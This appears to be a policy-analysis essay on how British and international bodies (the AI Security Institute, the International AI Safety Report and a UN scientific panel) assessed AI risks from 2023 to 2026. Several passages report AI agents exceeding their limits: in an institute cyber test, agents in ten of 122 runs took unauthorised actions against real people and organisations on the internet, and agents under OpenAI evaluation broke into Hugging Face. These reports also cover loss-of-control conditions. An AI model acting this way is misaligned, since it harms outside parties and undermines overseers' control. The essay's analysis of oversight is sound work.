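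The taskforce's first partners included ARC Evals (now METR), which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic; the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits; and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Except for the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on giving the public a say in AI, the partners were suited to studying weapons, hacking and loss of control.

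### The papers for Bletchley

A week before the summit, the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with two supporting papers. The discussion paper began its list of harms with damage to public information, disruption of the labour market, and bias. Misuse in science, cyberattack and disinformation came next, followed by loss of control.

The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, wrote one of the supporting papers, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The office described five possible worlds in 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and another in which it disappoints. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but noted that many experts considered one very unlikely. The other supporting paper, which looked ahead only to 2025, concluded that generative AI was more likely to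 amplify existing dangers than to create new ones. It ranked digital risks such as cybercrime highest.

Together, the three papers covered a broad list of risks, including present harms, and gave moderate estimates. But officials had already set a narrower scope for the summit in September, choosing misuse and loss of control as its two main risks and leaving most present harms off the main agenda. They said this did not mean they underestimated misinformation, bias or mass automation, which they thought existing national and international processes could handle better.

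In August, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) had proposed another way of organising the subject. The paper was written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. It divided risks by the stage at which they arise: design and training, immediate use, or longer-term spread through society. A flaw in training data could then appear beside a dangerous capability without anyone first having to decide whether it was a "present" or an "existential" problem.

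Janjeva and colleagues did not try to measure or rank the risks, and they left autonomous weapons and medical devices to more specialised guidance. They described present-day harms as "largely unaddressed". They warned that if experts kept disagreeing, the loudest voices, often from industry, would shape policy around their own interests. Their advice included reporting models to regulators, collecting records of AI incidents, and considering licences and liability for developers. They wanted the summit to hear from people already harmed by automated systems.

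More than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity, said it concentrated on remote risks, and objected that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little part in it. The summit did include one discussion of how frontier AI might affect society, including elections and jobs.

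A more forceful domestic process would have strengthened the government's answer. The existing process consisted mainly of the March white paper, which gave regulators principles to follow but no new powers. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, told Parliament that this would amount to "toothless exhortation".

At Bletchley, 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union, endorsed a declaration on frontier AI. Governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, and the participants commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

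### The institute's budget and contractors

The institute's job was to test advanced models and keep the government from being caught by surprise. Anthropic's Jack Clark said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one worked as quickly as a start-up. His praise is useful evidence of the institute's competence, but the institute assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic can decide how much access to allow it.

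Britain spends far more on this work than the United States. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, puts the American counterpart's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. The autumn 2026 Budget provided another £120 million for the institute, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had asked for the increase. Companies may have good reasons to want competent testing, but their support also suggests that they see little threat in an institute that cannot stop a release.

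Unlike consultancies, in-house assessors don't depend on winning the next contract, but they must recruit under civil-service rules. Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrated staff and that slow vetting could exclude experts who had not lived in Britain for long. The institute used special hiring approvals to avoid some of these constraints. It also trained other officials, and a course that Wallich helped develop reached more than 400 civil servants.

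The institute still buys help from outside suppliers, including Faculty, a London AI consultancy that also worked for the taskforce. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that Faculty resold OpenAI's models and advised public bodies on using them, and that its clients included the National Health Service and the Department for Education. Faculty also had experience of putting AI on military drones. It said it had rigorous ethical policies. In January 2026 Accenture, a much larger consultancy that sells AI services to governments and companies, agreed to buy Faculty.

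Faculty supplied evidence about the dangers of AI while also earning money from AI adoption, including adoption of products made by a company under test. This does not show that Faculty softened any result. The institute could reduce the conflict of interest by listing each contractor's relevant clients alongside the published work, as Mazzucato and Collington recommend for consultants generally.

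The same problem may arise with the new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of a £165 million initiative in the 2026 Budget. According to techUK, the initiative will receive up to £200 million in model access and credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers may find it harder to criticise these companies because they need this access to study the companies' models.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. According to the announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

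The institute's work had included bias. Its 2023 plans listed societal impacts among the subjects for testing, and in early 2024 it reported that an image generator had produced mostly non-white faces for prompts such as "a poor white person". Kyle's announcement cited no evidence that such problems had become less common or less harmful.

Politics explains the timing better. President Trump had returned to office the month before, and his vice-president had attacked heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris that week. Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's statement. On the day of the renaming, Kyle's department agreed with Anthropic to explore how the company's models could improve public services. Wallich gave GovInsider a more favourable explanation, that the new name reflected a strategic focus on larger-scale risks.

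Critics of the Bletchley summit had feared that work on extreme risks would displace work on present harms. The change of remit is a better example of such displacement than the summit, because ministers removed a subject that the assessor had been testing.

### A cyber test in July 2026

A 2026 test at the AI Security Institute produced evidence by accident. According to the Institute's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models to see whether AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) could solve it. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do.

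On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. In ten of the runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later.

Agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent and all the models equally likely to misbehave, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4.5 to 14 per cent. But the total came from several models, and one might account for most of the cases. All the runs also used the same challenge. The figure therefore isn't a basis for predicting how often agents will misbehave elsewhere, though it does show that they can misbehave even when experienced testers are running them.

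The incident may have influenced policy. On 12 October the government announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, as summarised in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Ministers would also consider how organisations should report near misses. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their own agents had breached outside systems, so officials had several reasons to act.

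### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

Another body covers many of the subjects missing from the institute's agenda. The Government Digital Service, then in the same department as the institute, set up a panel on the responsible use of AI in the public sector. The service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists an independent chair and 14 members, from organisations that include the TUC, Lloyds Banking Group, the Local Government Association and the parents' website Mumsnet. None works for a frontier AI developer, but one is a partner in a consultancy that advises public bodies on AI, so this panel also has potential conflicts of interest.

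Its chair is Jeni Tennison, the executive director of Connected by Data, and one member leads AI policy at the TUC. Their organisations had helped coordinate the protest letter to Sunak. By 2026 they had seats inside government, but their remit covered the state's own use of AI, not frontier models.

The panel first met on 2 March 2026. The minister for digital infrastructure attended, and members discussed priorities and the questions they should routinely ask project teams, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026). By June they were advising on Gov Voice, a reusable AI system for public services, and on AI tutoring for pupils.

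In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026) counted effectiveness, equity, security, environmental sustainability, democratic legitimacy and value for money as parts of responsible AI use. She wrote that public bodies struggle to check a chatbot's answers when they have no set of questions that staff have answered well. She also said that the panel is a pilot, not a governance body, and can't assure anyone that a department is using AI responsibly. Its members plan a final independent report at the end of their first term.

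Both bodies could assess a language model that a council uses to answer questions about housing benefit. The institute might test whether the model can help someone write malicious software. The panel might ask whether the model's answers are correct and whether tenants who speak little English can use it. If a private landlord used the same model to choose tenants and it favoured one ethnic group, the case would fall outside both remits and be a matter for the equality and data-protection regulators.

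This division has practical advantages, because people who are good at testing malware may know little about housing benefit, and vice versa. But neither body has to compare the two kinds of risk. In the late 1980s, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency did compare the agency's problems with one another, though they ranked them separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and harm to welfare. British ministers receive separate advice on each subject, so a risk's place on the agenda depends partly on the budget and standing of the body that studies it.

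Other policies divide the risks in the same way. In September 2026 the department published a toolkit for public bodies to manage AI risks. Its nine categories include fairness, transparency and accountability, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Bias had therefore become a matter for organisations that buy or run AI systems, while the government's main testers of the underlying models concentrated on security. On jobs, the Budget gave £23 million to an AI Economics Institute, less than a fifth of the new money for AISI. The sums may cover different periods, and the government also spends on employment elsewhere, but the gap gives some idea of where ministers wanted new expertise.

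### Consultations as drama

Outside experts can also try to influence the agenda by answering government consultations. Alison Powell and Fenwick McKelvey had both done so, in Britain and Canada, and in *AI policymaking as drama* they used that experience to examine consultations through their stages, roles and "ghosts". "Ghosts" draws on hauntology, the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that absent pasts and futures can continue to affect the present. An imagined future of very powerful AI is one example.

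Hilgartner had also compared expert advice to theatre, but he wrote mainly about how a panel keeps its disagreements from the public. Powell and McKelvey were more concerned with the uncomfortable position of experts who take part. Consultations give academics a real chance to contribute, but they also produce public messages that make AI seem inevitable or exaggerate its promise. A critic who submits evidence may challenge those messages, but her participation can also help officials claim that they have listened.

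The setting of the Bletchley summit fits this account. About 100 invited politicians, executives and researchers met in a country house, while many others spoke at the AI Fringe, a programme of events in London. In Canada, critics complained in 2023 that companies and industry groups dominated the government's consultations on its AI bill. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

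Two participants' experience can't establish how often consultations work this way. The idea of drama is also weak, like co-production, because it can fit almost any outcome. Powell and McKelvey are more useful as a guide to what to check next: whether officials had settled the main choice before inviting comments, and whether any submission changed it.

### Why there was still no frontier AI law

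Sunak gave the first explanation in October 2023, when he said companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he declined to rush into regulation, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This implied that the government had to assess AI before legislating.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme, but no bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers were afraid of losing investment, especially from the United States. Kyle said he had to approach the companies with humility and statecraft because they spent more on innovation than the British state. Labour had a worked-out alternative, in Kingdon's sense, but lacked the political will to introduce it.

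Reliance on the companies probably added to the caution. The institute can test unreleased models only if developers agree, and most leading developers are in the United States or China. In October 2026 ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* noted that the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, which implies that access had lapsed. A minister who values those tests has a reason not to antagonise the companies. A legal right of access would end this reliance, though it might be hard to enforce abroad.

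The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave another reason for not legislating at Labour's 2026 conference. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill."

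John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may face a civil claim from the owner, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also leaves out the main problem for Britain, which is that people there use models trained elsewhere, and attackers use such models against them.

Within weeks, after AI agents attacked government systems in Australia and elsewhere, he changed his tone and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers.

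On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with details to follow in later regulations. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment went much further, allowing ministers to inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer might be covered because, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

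Smith objected that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers, which is a serious point. She also feared that regulation would delay access to new models, and cited research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law when those delays happened, so such a law can't have caused them.

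In November 2026, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI in *Guardrails for growth* but found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They listed ten missing safeguards, including a right of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a release. More than three years earlier, Janjeva and colleagues had recommended sharing information about models with regulators and systematically collecting reports of incidents. AISI's staff had since learned a great deal about the models, but companies had no general duty to give them access.

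### The institute's letter to the Prime Minister

The clearest sign of the institute's influence came at the end of November, when its directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). One of them, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. The directors said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

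Part of the evidence concerned hacking. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, as reported in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. These figures measure progress on test tasks and are weaker evidence about the letter's main concern, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better ones without human involvement.

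Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, quoted the conclusion to senior MPs on 30 November, and his office published the letter that afternoon. He repeated the institute's wording and adopted human control as his main principle, which is stronger evidence of influence than a polite acknowledgement. But AI was already on his agenda. In September he had promised to put it at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. On 28 November he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. The letter more plausibly helped to move loss of control up that agenda and gave him an official source to cite.

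Burnham responded with a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a proposed international agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he still had to get the cyber bill through Parliament, and the statement included no separate frontier AI bill. He also asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, so its staff will be proposing remedies for the risks they assess.

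## 2023 to 2026: two international scientific panels

Britain also paid for an assessment that it wanted other governments to share. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, it commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 the United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members later elected Bengio as one of their two co-chairs. Neither body recommends policies, but their choices about which risks to cover and how to describe weak evidence can affect what officials pay attention to.

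### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The British government appoints the chair, who decides the report's scope and selects its writers and senior advisers, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl 2026), an essay on Bengio's overlapping appointments. The AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, citing first its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair.

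The report needed staff who answered to Bengio, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, as procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment, or at least a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had prepared one.

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how a draft becomes a report. More than 30 writers summarise existing research, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to three sets of reviewers:

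- the Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations
- senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts
- companies and civil-society organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND

Government nominees, including those from China and Kenya, give only technical feedback and can't require changes. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

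The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page that officials have since updated, sets out how to handle disagreement. Contributors should try to reach consensus, and the report should explain where and why the wider expert community disagrees. If differences remain, the report can note dissenting views. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that its 96 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". According to the 2026 disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any supporting government, so readers can't tell whether Hinton or Narayanan accepts a particular sentence.

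Companies and government nominees commented on the draft of the 2025 edition, and the writers used some of their suggestions, but no company or government could dictate the text. The UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence" over the content is therefore too strong.

### What the 2026 edition left out

The scope has been narrow from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio's team prepared for the Seoul summit that May, covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This excludes purpose-built tools, such as those that score defendants for courts, however much harm they do. The report also did not aim to assess every effect of general-purpose AI on society, or its benefits.

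Both full editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the number of chapters fell from 13 in 2025 to eight in 2026.

| Category | 2025 chapters | 2026 chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of opinion; cyberattack; biological and chemical weapons | Criminal uses of AI content; influence and manipulation; cyberattack; biological and chemical weapons |
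| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Bengio explained that, after extensive consultation, he and his colleagues had narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and he wanted the report to complement the UN panel, which would consider broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, but the General Assembly had not yet appointed the UN panel's members when the 2026 edition came out, so for some months no international panel of this kind was covering bias or privacy.

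The 2026 edition has a chapter on biological weapons and none on discrimination. That choice can influence the priorities of ministers who rely on the report, even if nobody recommends those priorities. The edition also devotes about 50 pages to managing risks, almost as many as to the risks themselves, and covers company safety practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models and the resilience of society. Climate scenarios made carbon removal look like an available option without recommending it, and a chapter on a safeguard could make that safeguard look available too.

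Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. Such a cautious standard may be right for a weapon that could kill millions, but few tests could rule out discrimination either, and discrimination no longer has its own chapter. AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data on their frequency and severity remains limited.

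The central idea is an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This framing is fair to both sides, but it treats AI policy mainly as a question of timing. Officials might also ask who should pay for the harm, or whether a company should build a particular system at all.

Facts about AI also go out of date between annual editions. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued a first interim update on capabilities in October, and Bengio and colleagues issued another on safeguards in November. The February 2026 edition estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By July, UN News (2026) was reporting more than one billion users of conversational AI.

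### The United States withholds support

The countries listed as nominating members for the 2026 edition include Britain, China and India, but not the United States. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the 2025 edition.

TIME reported in February 2026 that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final report. Bengio confirmed this, but TIME said it was unclear whether Washington objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements. The administration does not seem to have given a public reason. Withdrawal is the more plausible explanation, because the United States had left the World Health Organization the month before and within days voted against the UN's AI panel.

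The decision did not stop publication, which did not require American approval. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities helped write the edition, and American companies reviewed it, so its scientific credibility suffered little. But it lost the acceptance of the government with the most power over frontier developers, and gaining that acceptance was one of the main reasons for having an international report.

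### The UN panel and its forty members

The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, following the advice of an earlier, temporary UN advisory body. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its job is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Members may also write briefs on subjects they choose. Their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum with no power to regulate.

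An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 people based on expertise, discipline, region and gender, and gave some weight to governments' nominations. No country could have more than two members. Members serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

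The consensus broke down over the appointments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Guterres, quoted by Euronews (2026), called the panel a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI".

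The UN panel's members include Joëlle Barral, a research executive at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, as SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported from Slovakia. All members serve in a personal capacity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, and at most three experts with industry ties in any working group. Companies would then have contributed knowledge mainly from outside the panel, whereas the UN appointed some of their employees as members who help form its collective judgements.

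At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

### A report in 120 days

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after that meeting and five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

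- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and information
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how reliable AI is, and how to manage and govern it

These domains cover much of what the International AI Safety Report had dropped, as well as benefits, which Bengio's other report mostly leaves aside. But the seven domains are not ranked, and delegates had less than a week before the meeting to work out what mattered most.

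The central warning of the panel's summary is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The summary also describes an "evidence challenge", in which governments need scientific evidence but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This closely resembles the "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report, except that the summary mentions the risk of waiting and omits the risk of acting too early.

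Guterres went further at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait." In the panel's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. All three were free to hold these views, but a delegate who followed only the launch would have heard the report's sponsors call for action, even though the report was not supposed to prescribe anything.

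Some critics objected to the report's basic categories. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared its definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU. He found that the new definition was further removed from the people who design and train the systems, and he expected policymakers to copy it. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the report states elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm. His concern is still reasonable, because officials often reuse definitions without the surrounding text.

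In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubted that the mandate could be "non-political". The panel warned that a few firms and countries control AI, yet favoured spreading it quickly to poorer countries, which would have to rely on those same firms for computing power. Whether faster access is worth that dependence is a political choice that evidence can only partly settle.

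### Consensus and developers' evidence

A week after the report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of it. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that readers could not check how the panel's members had reached their conclusions, but they did not accuse the panel of capture. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was criticising how an idea she had supported was carried out.

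The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus. The researchers found that the panel instead presented a "smoothed broad consensus" with a general note that no member endorsed every point, so readers could not tell which points members disputed, or how many. The researchers also objected that the panel covered frontier AI and catastrophic risk more fully than the existing harms of ordinary systems. This emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members, and the panel had not published its method for choosing topics. It could have answered much of this objection by listing the topics it considered and explaining why it gave each the space it did.

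Their other main objection was to the evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about capabilities relied heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. These included benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

For example, the security blog flyingpenguin said in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* that the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities took its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic pages and a post by a partner in Anthropic's security project. If so, the box contains no independent evidence about the model. The claims could still be true, but Anthropic benefits from a reputation for building powerful models and being candid about them.

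Panels can't easily avoid this problem, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Climate scientists, by contrast, can take their own temperature readings. Government testers such as Britain's institute offer a partial check, but they need permission too. A panel can at least state who ran each test and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it.

### The brief on loss of control

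By July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced on 21 September as world leaders met in New York. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system. The system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system.

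Members neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Yet the announcement also included the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and the news agency dpa-AFX used a version of that phrase in its opening sentence.

Guterres issued a statement supporting the brief the same day. That day, 22 countries also adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort, and the signatories indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. The declaration is weak evidence of the panel's influence, since 22 governments would normally have agreed on most of such a text before the brief appeared. The brief's central facts weren't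 new, since METR had reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Like the experts who reviewed the EPA's risk ranking, the panel mainly added authority and a general interpretation to work that others had done.

At a public event that day, several members warned against apocalyptic language. Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Her employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but Ressa, who has often criticised technology companies, also wanted more nuance. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

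### Donors and declared interests

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report named these funders without giving the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind support. The panel had also not published individual members' declarations of interests.

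Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. According to Kahl, UN officials assessed the declarations before nomination and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. The objection is therefore that outsiders can't see the results of these assessments, which is less serious than having no checks.

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, refers to an acknowledgement that "conflicts" existed, not that a donor had changed a finding. A system that requires disclosure and recusal assumes that some members will have conflicts. The panel has publicly answered doubts about its independence by stating that members serve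 in a personal capacity and have to disclose their interests, but this does not tell outsiders who recused themselves from which discussion.

A known example of such a tie is LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded. Its first donors in 2025 included Open Philanthropy, which had earlier funded OpenAI. The donation gave Bengio no financial stake in OpenAI, whose products he has often called dangerous. But like RAND's grants, it supports a researcher who already considers catastrophic risk a priority, and readers of the panel's work on loss of control would want to know about it.

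### The comparison with the IPCC

The UN panel works very differently from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to which Guterres's officials and many journalists have likened it. The IPCC's members are governments. They meet in plenary, set its rules, agree the outline of each report and elect a bureau of scientists. The bureau selects authors from the names that governments and other organisations put forward. The authors write several drafts, and outside experts and governments comment on them. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate, authors had to address more than 78,000 comments.

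Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while authors check each change against the full report. This gives governments real power over the part that ministers read. In Berlin in 2014, they removed charts comparing the growth of emissions in richer and poorer groups of countries, though the material stayed in the longer documents. But because governments have accepted every sentence of the summary, they can't easily disown it later.

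The UN's AI panel has no such step. Tucker and colleagues had said it was unclear whether governments would filter the text, but the panel's secretariat has largely answered them by stating that findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". On this point the panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC is.

The UN panel's rules are much less developed. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution. The plenaries of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity decide the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports, but the AI resolution set out no process for making such rules. Oweke also reports that states were unwilling to place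 the secretariat in the UN's digital technology office. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The Umeå researchers want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat because that office has its own policy aims.

The International AI Safety Report lies between the two models. Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text. Bengio could therefore publish without American agreement, and the United States could withhold support without identifying any sentence it disputed. Under line-by-line approval, American officials would have had to argue for changes in front of other governments and the authors, but they might also have weakened or blocked the text.

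Copying the whole IPCC procedure would be a mistake for AI, because its assessment cycles last five to seven years and an AI report would be obsolete long before governments had finished editing it. But an AI panel could adopt some practices of the IPCC and the European Medicines Agency without giving any government a veto. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and its authors use a fixed scale of words for confidence and likelihood. A standing committee reviews the authors' interests, although their disclosures are confidential. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database.

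### What 272 experts ranked highest

Neither AI panel ranks the risks it covers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) tried to rank AI risks with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Of the 272 specialists recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the analysis.

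The experts considered 24 risks from a catalogue that combines 74 earlier frameworks. For severity, they rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers averaged the answers for two scenarios, one with business as usual and one in which governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

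| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The five mean scores span only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The percentages differ more, but the 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4, overlaps with the interval for every other risk in the table. These intervals measure uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not whether the experts are right.

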